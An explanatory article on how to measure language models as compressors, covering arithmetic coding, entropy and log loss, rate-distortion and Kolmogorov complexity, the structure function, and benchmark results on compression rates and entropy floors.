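# Measuring how well a language model compresses its training data: complexity and reconstruction error

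## What compression, complexity and reconstruction error mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the probabilities fit the training text. That text is much larger than the model. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, puts the text at trillions of words, or tens of terabytes, and the model at gigabytes. Yet the model can recite some passages, continue others plausibly and answer questions about much of the rest.

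A language model can be seen as a compressed form of its training text, but on its own it lacks the procedure for recovering the original that a compressed file normally comes with. It is therefore unclear in what sense training compresses the text, or how to measure how well it does so. The proposed answers draw on two older fields. Information theory deals with the number of bits needed to describe the output of a random source, and the theory of computation makes it possible to ask how many bits are needed to describe a single file.

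### From probabilities to bits

An efficient code gives short codewords to common things and long ones to rare things. If codewords are written without separators, none may be the beginning of another, which limits how many can be short. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state this limit, the Kraft inequality: a code of this kind with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … exists exactly when the sum of all the 2^(−l) is at most 1. A 3-bit codeword therefore uses up an eighth of the allowed total. If each token gets a share of that total equal to its probability p, its codeword should have a length of −log₂ p bits. A token of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one of probability 1/8 takes 3, and one to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15.

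No codeword is 0.15 bits long, but arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works with a language model. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, in a fixed order, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, gets the probabilities for the next token from the model, divides that part in the same way, and repeats this until the end of the text.

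Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, in alphabetical order "cat", "sat" and "the", and the text is "the cat sat". The model's probabilities for the first token are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. After "the" they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after "the cat" they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Token | Its probability | Interval that remains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.74 |
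| cat | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 1.00 |
| sat | 0.8 | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.32 |

The final interval has a width of 0.24, the product of the three probabilities, and −log₂ 0.24 is 2.06 bits, the sum of the three tokens' bit counts. To record the interval, the encoder repeatedly halves the line from 0 to 1 until one of the pieces fits inside the interval. The piece from 0.5 to 0.625 fits, and its binary name is 100. The encoder therefore needs three bits for the text, while a fixed-length code would need six, two for each token.

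The decoder reads 100 as the number 0.5 and runs the same model. Since 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 1, the first token was "the". Since it also lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the second was "cat", and the same step gives "sat" as the third. A real system also needs an end-of-text token or a token count to know when to stop. If the text had ended with "the" instead, a token to which the model gave a probability of only 0.1, the final interval would have run from 0.67 to 0.70 and the shortest code would have been 101011, which is six bits instead of three. The decoder would still have recovered the text exactly, because bad predictions only make the code longer.

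The encoder rounds up to whole bits once per text, not once per token, so rounding adds very little. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the compressed length at no more than 2 bits above −log₂ of the probability of the complete text, however long the text is. So hardly anyone who measures compression with a language model needs to build the encoder. As *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes, one can calculate the compression rate directly from the model's loss.

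*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) does this with text that appeared in July 2026. It adds up −log₂ p over all the tokens of a document and divides by the document's original size in bits. Dividing by the number of tokens would be unfair, because different models split the same text into different tokens. Gemma-4-31B needs 6.0% of the original size on average over 14 kinds of text, 9.2% for English fiction, and 3.2% for C++ code, which is much more predictable. These percentages leave out the model's weights, which the decoder also needs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) mentions that, strictly speaking, the bits for the model's parameters should be counted too.

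### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

How short can the code get? Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, answered this for a source whose probabilities one knows. The entropy of a random variable X is its average cost under its own probabilities:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of the opening distribution in the toy example (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) is 1.37 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 bits if all three tokens were equally likely. No uniquely decodable code has an average length below the entropy, and the best code that encodes outcomes one at a time comes within 1 bit of it. In an early estimate, Shannon found English to be roughly 50% redundant, ignoring structure that spans more than about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and see whether someone could restore them.

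Nobody knows the true probabilities of text, so a language model has to make do with its own. Log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average price that it pays per token:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

In the toy example, the average is 2.06/3, or 0.69 bits per token. Training consists largely of lowering this number. Delétang and colleagues point out that, in that sense, the usual training objective is already a compression objective.

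On average, log loss is the entropy of the source plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for wrong probabilities. Suppose a source emits "yes" and "no" equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit, but the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.15 bits for each "yes" and 3.32 bits for each "no", which averages 1.74 bits. A better model could remove the extra 0.74 bits, but no model could average less than 1 bit. With real text we observe only the total, so we can't tell from a loss of 2 bits per token whether nearly all of it is irreducible or the model still has plenty to learn.

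Mutual information measures what one variable tells about another. Write H(X|Z) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Z is known. Then

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

If X is one of eight equally likely tokens and Z indicates only whether X is among the first four, knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X from 3 bits to 2, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Independent variables have no mutual information. Shannon also proved that no operation on a received signal can increase the information it carries about the original. Likewise, a neural network layer that uses only the output of the layer below cannot recover information about the text that the lower layer has dropped.

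### Compression that loses something

The compression described so far is lossless, meaning the original can be recovered exactly, as with a zip file. Lossy compression gives up exact recovery for a smaller file. Conklin's example is a phone photograph that takes up 25 megabytes as a raw bitmap and 3 megabytes as a JPEG, with no visible difference.

A language model can serve as either a lossless or a lossy compressor. Together with a file of arithmetic code, it reproduces its text exactly, but the file is large. If Gemma-4-31B compressed 10 terabytes of training text as well as it compresses new text, the code would take up about 600 gigabytes, while the weights, at two bytes each, take up about 63 gigabytes. Without the code, the weights are a lossy compression of the text, so to say what the model preserves, one must also say how much error is acceptable.

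Rate-distortion theory, also Shannon's, makes the trade exact. Choose a distortion measure d(x,y) that scores how bad it is to get back y when the original was x. In the modern notation of Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems*, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;Y), over all ways of producing Y from X with average distortion at most D

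This is the smallest number of bits per sample that keeps the average error within D. Shannon showed that no code can do better than this rate, and that codes can come as close to it as one likes by encoding long enough stretches of data at once.

Only a few cases have a neat formula. The standard one is a Gaussian variable (a bell curve) with squared error as the distortion. Its entropy, in the version for continuous quantities, is ½ log₂(2πe × variance). After decoding there remains an error whose mean square is D, and among all errors of that size a Gaussian one has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πeD). The mutual information is therefore at least the difference between the two, and a suitable code reaches it:

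R(D) = ½ log₂(variance / D)

With a variance of 1, a squared error of 1 requires no bits, because the receiver can guess the mean every time. An error of 1/2 requires half a bit, 1/4 requires one bit and 1/16 requires two. Each halving of the permitted squared error adds half a bit, so perfect accuracy would require infinitely many. The number of bits needed to describe a continuous quantity therefore depends on the precision required. This applies to the weights of a neural network too, at least until someone decides how many digits to store.

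### Complexity without probabilities

Entropy is a property of a source, not of a single file. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is an enormous and intricate book. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of three people who arrived at an alternative in the 1960s, doubted that the probabilistic definition could be applied to a novel.

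The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, though for short strings this constant can outweigh everything else. A string's complexity is never much more than its length, because a program can simply contain the string. Text can be compressed well below its length, but most strings cannot. By the counting argument in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), at most one string in 1,024 of any given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

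No program can compute this quantity for every string. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the proof, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose such a program existed. A second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least one million bits. The second program would consist of some fixed code, including the first program, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. It might be a few thousand bits long in total. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the first program cannot exist. If the fixed code were longer than a million bits, a larger number would lead to the same contradiction, since writing a number takes only about as many bits as its logarithm.

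One can approximate a string's complexity from above by running every program up to the length of the string for a limited time, keeping the shortest that prints it, and repeating with more time. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. An ordinary compressor gives an upper bound with far less computation. Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of the original size with gzip and 23.0% with LZMA2, so the complexity of that file is at most about 230 megabytes plus the size of a small decompressor. A language model also gives an upper bound if the bits of the model are included.

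The looseness of such bounds is a matter of judgement. Ordinary compressors find no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with pseudorandom generators, whose output has a short description that an observer with realistic computing power cannot find without the secret starting value. Vitányi's working assumption is that natural data contain few hidden regularities of this sort, so a good compressor gets close to the length of the shortest description. This assumption seems reasonable for text.

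### Text, weights and internal states

Much of the disagreement about language models as compressors comes from people compressing different things. They may compress the text, the weights that training produces, or the internal states, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it reads a passage. In each case "complexity" means a number of bits held, but the bits belong to different objects, so there is no reason to expect the three counts to agree. "Reconstruction error" is whatever one fails to recover, and it also takes a different form for each object.

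For the text, the reconstruction error is the log loss, which is the number of bits per token that the arithmetic code must add to the model's predictions to recover it exactly.

Lossless methods compress a model's weights only slightly. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip and LZMA2 reduced the weights of a small model with 38 million parameters to 92.2% and 89.1% of their original size, respectively. Larger savings require changing the weights, for instance by rounding them to fewer digits. It hardly matters whether the new weights resemble the old ones if the model predicts as well as before, so the natural measure of error is how much the change increases log loss.

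For the internal states, the error is the information about a target that they fail to keep. Call the context X, the states Z and the target Y, which for a language model is usually the next token. The context carries I(X;Y) bits about the target, and the states carry I(Z;Y) bits, which cannot be more. The error, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), is again measured in log loss. It is the number of extra bits per token that an ideal predictor would need if it saw only the states and not the full context. An actual model may predict less well than the ideal predictor and need more.

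There are four main views of what to measure. The first uses prediction loss, so a model compresses text well if the text takes few bits to encode with the model's predictions. Tan and colleagues score models this way. The second also counts the bits needed to describe the model. Delétang and colleagues do this when they adjust their compression rates for model size with a two-part code, a message that contains the model followed by the data encoded with it. The third measures the model's complexity as the size of its weights after they have been compressed as far as a fixed loss allows. The fourth, used by Conklin, evaluates the model's internal states using the information bottleneck, the problem of keeping as little information as possible about an input while keeping what predicts the target.

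## Why complexity alone does not measure compression

A lossless compressor can be judged by the size of its files alone. A model of some data, however, may be small either because it captures the data in few bits or because it captures nothing. Measuring the reconstruction error distinguishes the two cases.

### Three models of one string

Suppose a string of 10,000 binary symbols alternates between 0 and 1, and noise that flips each symbol with probability 0.1 happens to flip exactly 1,000 of them. Someone wants to send the noisy string with a two-part code and has three models to choose from.

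Model A treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. It takes almost no bits to state, but each symbol then takes 1 bit to encode. Model B consists of the alternating rule and the flip rate, which might take about 50 bits to state. It gives a probability of 0.9 to the symbol that fits the rule, so the 9,000 unflipped symbols take 0.152 bits each and the 1,000 flipped ones take 3.32 bits each, about 4,690 bits in all. Model C is a 10,000-bit lookup table of the whole string, so encoding the data takes no further bits.

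| Model | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fair coin | about 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B: alternation with 10% flips | 50 | 4,690 | 4,740 |
| C: lookup table | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Choosing by complexity alone gives us Model A, and choosing by reconstruction error alone gives us Model C. Model B has the lowest total of the two, and it is the only model that makes the message shorter than the string. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about lookup tables in general. A lookup table removes all the uncertainty about the data, but storing the table takes as many bits as it removes, so it compresses nothing.

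We can also compare the models as lossy compressors. If the sender transmits only the alternating rule and leaves out the flips, the receiver gets about 10% of the symbols wrong. With Model A, the receiver can only guess and gets about half of them wrong. The rule therefore cuts errors from 50% to 10% using at most 50 bits. Reducing errors further takes many more bits because the flips have no pattern. By rate-distortion theory, it takes at least another 1,826 bits to get from 10% errors to 5%, and about 4,690 to get from 10% to zero.

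Even the 10% depends on what counts as an error. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a picture of rain, where the sender transmits only the information that it shows rain and the receiver places the drops at random. The receiver of our string could likewise flip 1,000 symbols at random. The result would look more like the original than a clean alternation does, but it would differ from the original in about 18% of places instead of 10%. The clean version is therefore better by symbol-by-symbol error, but worse by a measure of how typical the result looks.

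### What a single number leaves open

If we know only that a model of the string has a complexity of 50 bits, we can't tell how well it fits the string. It could be Model B, or it could be a rule of the same length that repeats 0011. That rule matches the alternation in only half of all places, which is no better than guessing. We can't judge a neural network by its complexity alone either. A short program and a random seed can generate the starting weights of an untrained network, so its Kolmogorov complexity is very low, though it has learned nothing about text.

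Error alone is no better a measure of compression. The lookup table has zero error, and so does the alternating rule together with a list of the flipped places, which takes about 4,740 bits. If the string continues, the rule predicts symbol 10,001 correctly nine times out of ten, but the table doesn't help predict it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi note that maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the data most probable, tends to select the most complex model available unless complexity is limited.

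Kolmogorov complexity measures the string itself, without a choice of model, but it lumps together the bits that come from structure and the bits that come from randomness, as *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) explains. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is about 4,740 bits, but so is that of a string with 4,740 coin tosses followed by 5,260 zeros, which has a quite different structure. A two-part code can separate the two kinds of bits, but that gives two numbers again.

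### The Kolmogorov structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed looking at the whole trade-off between the two. A model, in his version, is a finite set of strings that contains the data x. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. Once the receiver has the list, the sender only has to give the position of x in it, which takes log₂ of the size of the set. The structure function gives the best that any model can do within a budget of a bits:

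h(a) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have a complexity of at most a

Grünwald and Vitányi point out that, as a model of a string x, the set of all strings of the same length underfits because it represents only the length of x. The set that contains only x overfits because it represents every conceivable property of x.

For our string, the curve starts with Model A. With almost no model bits, the best set is all 2^10,000 strings of this length, so h is 10,000. With slightly more, the model can specify the first few symbols of the string, and each extra model bit saves one data bit. At 50 bits, assuming that no shorter program captures the alternation, the curve drops by more than 5,000, because the model can now describe the set of all strings that differ from a perfect alternation in exactly 1,000 places. The log-size of this set is about 4,684, a few bits less than Model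 B needs for the data, because the set fixes the exact number of flips. After that, the model starts to record where the flips are, and each extra model bit again saves one data bit. The curve reaches zero at about 4,740 bits, where the set contains only x.

Model C is that same set written out in 10,000 bits, so it lies far to the right of the point where the curve first reaches zero. This is a wasteful way to memorise a string that has a pattern.

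The curve cannot fall much lower than this. A set and a position in it together describe x, so a + h(a) is at least the Kolmogorov complexity of x, up to a constant. On a graph this limit is a diagonal line, and the simplest model on it is the minimal sufficient statistic. Here that is Model B, which describes the string's structure in 50 bits. The remaining 4,690 or so bits are noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, at each model size, the curve's height above the line measures how much regularity the best model of that size misses, up to a term logarithmic in the string's length. For Model A this is 10,000 − 4,740, or 5,260 bits.

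This example is simple because its source is known. In general, no program can compute where the curve first meets the line. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also showed that, within the obvious limits, the curve can have any shape. For some strings, the curve reaches the line only when the model is nearly as complex as the string itself, so these strings can't be split into a short rule and noise.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) applies the structure function to language models. It replaces the sets with probability distributions, which Grünwald and Vitányi show makes only a logarithmic difference. The vertical axis then becomes the total log loss on the text. Pan and colleagues expect a growing model to learn syntax first, since it recurs in every sentence, then common facts, then rarer ones, and finally random variation such as different wordings of the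 same fact. They trained models of different sizes on a dataset in which some facts appeared much more often than others. The small models learned only the most frequent facts, and the larger ones also learned rarer ones. This fits the theory, though the experiment varied network size, which is not the same as the number of bits the network holds.

### Four ways to combine the two numbers

A curve is awkward to report, so most measures reduce it to one number.

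The simplest method is to add complexity and error, which gives the description length. An extra model bit is then worthwhile if it saves more than one data bit. Model B saves 0.53 bits per symbol, so on a string of fewer than about 94 symbols it would save less than its own 50 bits, and Model A would have the lower total even though the alternation is real. The sum does not show the split between structure and noise. The total is 4,740 bits both for Model B with its encoded data and for the rule with the full list of flips built into the model. Grünwald and Vitányi mention the extreme case of a completely random string, for which the simplest model and one that memorises everything have the same total. They recommend choosing the least complex of the tied models, which works but requires looking at complexity separately.

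Another approach is to fix the acceptable error and look for the least complex model within it. DeMoss and colleagues do this for a network's weights, looking for the simplest altered weights whose loss differs from that of the original weights by less than a tolerance. For our string, a tolerance of 1 bit per symbol gives Model A, and a tolerance of zero gives the rule with the list of flips. A tolerance of 0.6 bits gives a cruder version of Model B that rounds the flip rate to one in four. The rounding removes a few model bits but adds more than 1,000 data bits, which doesn't affect the choice because the error is still within the tolerance. The result therefore depends heavily on a tolerance that someone has to choose. DeMoss and colleagues note that one could choose the tolerance that minimises the description length, but this amounts to adding complexity and error.

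One can set the trade-off explicitly by minimising complexity + β × error, where β is the number of extra model bits one would accept to save one data bit. This selects Model A when β is below about 0.01, Model B when it is between 0.01 and 1, and memorising the flips when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the objective is the plain sum, and Model B again ties with memorising the flips. The information bottleneck has the same form. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) states it as minimising I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z), where X, Z and Y are again the context, the internal states and the target. Subtracting useful information is equivalent to adding error, because the information available about the target is fixed. Choosing a single value of β discards the rest of the curve, and nothing in the data determines which value is right.

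Finally, one can divide the data bits saved by the model bits used. Model B saves 5,310 data bits with 50 model bits, a ratio of about 106. A table of only the first 100 symbols saves 100 bits with 100, so its ratio is 1. The table of all 10,000 symbols also has a ratio of 1, although it holds a hundred times as much. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much a model has learned, and it can even fall when a model learns more. Suppose the string had a second regularity that took 50 bits to state and saved 500. Adding it to Model B would shorten the description by 450 bits but lower the ratio from 106 to 58. The same caution applies to the ratio that Conklin and colleagues use for language models, which approaches 1 as a model nears any point on their bound on compression, whether its internal states keep a little information or a lot.

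Of the four, I would not trust the ratio unless at least one of its two parts is reported with it, but the other three can't be interpreted from a single number either.

### Equal loss, different complexity

Complexity is still worth measuring because it can distinguish between models with the same loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) points out that a network can reach the same loss either by memorising its training data, which takes up a relatively large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution that needs few of them. Knowing which it did could help predict how it will behave on unfamiliar data.

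DeMoss and colleagues observed such a difference. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible equations. The networks soon got all the training equations right but still failed on the others. Much later, the networks trained with regularisation, which limits how much information the weights can hold, began to solve the unseen equations too. This delayed improvement is called grokking. The complexity of these networks' weights rose while they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, complexity generally stayed high and the networks never generalised. Training accuracy could not have been used to detect the change, because it was perfect before and after.

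Comparing memorising and generalising networks gives strong evidence that complexity measures something loss does not, but both networks fit the training equations, so the comparison already holds the error fixed. The complexity measurement also depends on a limit on error. DeMoss and colleagues rounded and simplified each network's weights only as far as a loss tolerance allowed, then compressed them with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. A looser tolerance gave the same network a lower complexity. When they compressed the original weights without simplifying them, the file size barely changed during training, because the file was mostly noise from the random starting weights and the training process.

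Urdshals and colleagues compress networks up to a fixed increase in loss. They compare the results with the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that describes weight settings whose loss is nearly the same. Without any limit on loss, the simplest network would have every weight set to zero, so it would compress to almost nothing but could not do any arithmetic.

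## The view that prediction loss is the measure

The first of the four views measures compression by prediction loss alone. The argument for it is that log loss and code length are the same number, so it follows without any experiment that a model that predicts a text better also compresses it better.

Conversely, any compressor can serve as a predictor. One appends each possible next character to the text, compresses the result, and gives that character a probability proportional to 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits it adds. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete half-finished images, but its completions were much noisier than those of a large language model.

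Loss is also cheap to measure. The model reads the text once, and nobody has to write questions or grade answers. The method therefore suits base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The one necessary correction is for tokens of different lengths:

bits per byte = bits per token / bytes per token

Tan and colleagues tested 80 models whose tokenisers average between about 3.75 and 4.5 bytes per token on English fiction. Suppose a model that averages 3.75 bytes per token has a loss of 3.6 bits per token, and one that averages 4.5 has a loss of 4.0. The first model's loss is 0.96 bits per byte and the second's is 0.89, so the second compresses better despite its higher loss per token.

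### Chinchilla on text, images and speech

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, to compress one gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and Chinchilla compressed each piece separately. The ordinary compressors below had an advantage because they worked on the whole gigabyte. PNG is an image format and FLAC is an audio format.

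| Compressed size, % of original | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech instead, but Chinchilla compresses better with either pair of figures. On random bytes, which nothing can compress, its output was 100.8% of the original size.

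Delétang and colleagues attribute a text model's ability to compress speech to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the patterns of a piece while reading it, without any change to its weights. In line with this, the compression rate improved as the model read more of a piece. Small transformers did not have this ability. One with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

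Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, which weakens the Wikipedia result as evidence. The images and speech are a fairer test, since they are unlikely to have been in the training text in any form.

### Spreading the cost of the weights

All these figures assume that the receiver already has Chinchilla. As Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, point out, a receiver without the weights would have to repeat the training, which is the idea behind codes that avoid sending them. The adjusted compression rate includes the weights instead:

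adjusted rate = (encoded data + weights) / original data

At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes. On one gigabyte of Wikipedia, its adjusted rate is 14,008%, with 8.3 percentage points from the encoded text and the rest from the weights. The weights stay the same size however much text is compressed, so the adjusted rate falls as the amount of text grows. The next table extends the results to larger amounts of text, assuming each model's raw rate on Wikipedia stays the same.

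| Adjusted rate, % | Weights | 1 GB | 100 GB | 1 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | none | 32.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 211.3 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 14 GB | 1,410.2 | 24.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 14,008.3 | 148.3 | 22.3 | 9.7 |

The 70-billion-parameter model overtakes gzip at about 580 gigabytes of data, but overtakes the 7-billion-parameter version only at about 6.6 terabytes. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern with small transformers on up to a gigabyte of Wikipedia. For each amount of data there was a best model size, beyond which the adjusted rate got worse.

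The figure of 14,008% is correct for sending a single gigabyte, but it is a poor guide to training text, which Conklin put at tens of terabytes. At that scale the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model add about one percentage point or less to the compression rate, so a supporter of the loss view can fairly say that leaving them out hardly changes the total. Leaving them out can still change a comparison between models. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the raw rate by 1.9 points, but at 10 terabytes the extra weights cancel about two thirds of that gain.

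Neural networks can also beat standard compressors on a single gigabyte of data if they are small enough. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained transformers of 0.8 to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of data and tested them on a gigabyte from other sources. The best one compressed audio to 49% of its original size, counting the model's weights, while FLAC compressed it to 54%. Unlike Chinchilla, these models beat the standard compressors only on the kinds of data they were trained on.

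### Loss and benchmark scores

Some supporters say that loss tracks what a model can do, as well as being equivalent to code length. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and three co-authors compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected roughly 100 million characters of recent text (web pages, GitHub code or mathematics papers) and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode it, using the same context length for all models.

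The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The fitted line's predictions of a model's average score were typically off by about three percentage points, which is no more than a change of prompt can cause. The correlation for knowledge and common sense stopped improving at about three million characters of text, a surprisingly small amount.

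The choice of text mattered more. The relation was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models gave suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark questions and had probably trained on some of them. Excluding them was reasonable, and it illustrates an advantage of loss on new text, which is harder to prepare for. But the fitted line therefore describes only models whose scores the researchers trusted.

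The relation between compression and ability may not be linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found a logarithmic relation between bits per character and coding ability. A logarithmic curve looks nearly straight over a short range, so the linear and logarithmic findings could both be right for the models tested, but extending the straight line to much better models would be risky. A correlation across models also doesn't show that better compression produces the ability, because larger models with more training tend to do better on both.

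### Eighty models on new text

The broadest recent measurements are those of Tan and colleagues, who tested 80 base models with 0.1 to 36 billion parameters on 500 documents from each of their 14 categories of new text. They fitted the compression rate as a function of P, the number of parameters in billions:

rate = 3.20 × P^(−0.290) + 5.33

The last term is the fitted floor, the percentage that the rate would approach if models of this kind grew without limit. The rest is the excess, which falls by about half when the number of parameters grows tenfold. The fit accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models, which is a lot given how differently their developers built and trained them. Tan and colleagues also fitted the curve to each type of text, and then again to only the models that no model of equal or smaller size beats.

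| Text | Excess removed by 10× parameters | Floor, all models (%) | Floor, best models for their size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Code | 52% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Scientific papers | 51% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 49% | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| News | 39% | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| English fiction | 29% | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Results on fiction improve most slowly with model size, and the floor for fiction is also the least certain. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the 80 models on fiction, is at 9.2%, and the estimated floor is either 3.2 or 1.7 points lower, depending on which models are included in the fit. The floors also depend on these models' training data and methods, so they are not properties of the language.

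Here too, models with lower rates on scientific papers and code tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between rate and accuracy.

Which model compresses best depends on the text. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beats Gemma-4-31B on mathematics papers, at 5.8% against 6.0%, but loses on fiction, at 9.7% against 9.2%. Tan and colleagues found that, after adjusting for each model's overall rate, performance on code was almost unrelated to performance on news. The ranking also depends on context length. On scientific papers, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B compressed the second kilobyte slightly better than Qwen3-8B did, but compressed the second half of a 32-kilobyte document clearly worse. Losses are therefore comparable between models only when measured on the same text with the same amount of context.

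### How much of the loss is irreducible

A model's average loss on new text cannot be lower than the entropy of the text, so every measurement of that loss gives an upper bound on the entropy. It is hard to find out how far below the bound the entropy lies.

Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated its entropy at about 1 bit per character. Language models at first gave similar values. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured 3.7 bits per token with Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

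Longer contexts lower the bound. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the code length of web text under four models as the context grew. It was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though for poetry it seemed to level off. They note that this is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as the context grows, although the decline is much slower than earlier data suggested. If the conjecture is true, any positive floor applies only to a given context length.

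*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates such curves to 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for C4, a 2019 collection of web pages, and 1.20 for poetry. The C4 figures are probably too high. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured a loss of 0.60 bits per byte for GLM-4.5-Base on a sample of C4, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. Either the extrapolated values are limits of the models whose curves were extrapolated, or GLM-4.5-Base had seen some of those pages in training.

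To avoid the second possibility, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor on web pages from August 2026. They fitted curves to the losses of five model families of different sizes, with one floor for all five. The best fit put the floor at 0.46 bits per byte, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.48. The upper end of the range is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the lowest that any model had reached. By the best fit, only 5% of this model's loss can be removed, but the range allows anything from nothing to 22%.

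This uncertainty doesn't affect rankings, because the entropy of a text is the same for every model and cancels when we subtract one loss from another. It does affect claims about how much a model has left to learn. Kimi-K2-Base has a loss 2% higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the same pages. If the entropy is 0.46, DeepSeek's excess loss above it is 28% smaller than Kimi's, but if the entropy is 0.38, it is only 8% smaller. Comparisons between texts have the same problem. As a percentage of original size, Gemma-4-31B's compressed C++ is about a third of its compressed fiction, but this could be because C++ has less entropy rather than because the model has learned it better.

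### Training text and new text

The entropy floor does not prevent memorisation. A model that has stored a passage can predict it with almost no loss, however unpredictable the passage was. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) argue in *Know Your Limits* that pushing the training loss below the entropy of the data is harmful, because the model then predicts new text less well than one whose training stops when the loss reaches the entropy.

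Memorisation seems to lower measured loss in practice. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) describes a compressor built on Llama-3 that shrank well-known public literature by a factor of 20.5, but news from December 2025, after the model's training, by a factor of only 10.7. Literature and news are different kinds of text, so this is not a clean comparison. However, the models that Tan and colleagues tested compressed new fiction less well than new news, so the difference in genre should have made the literature harder to compress. Memorisation of the books is therefore the likelier explanation for the gap.

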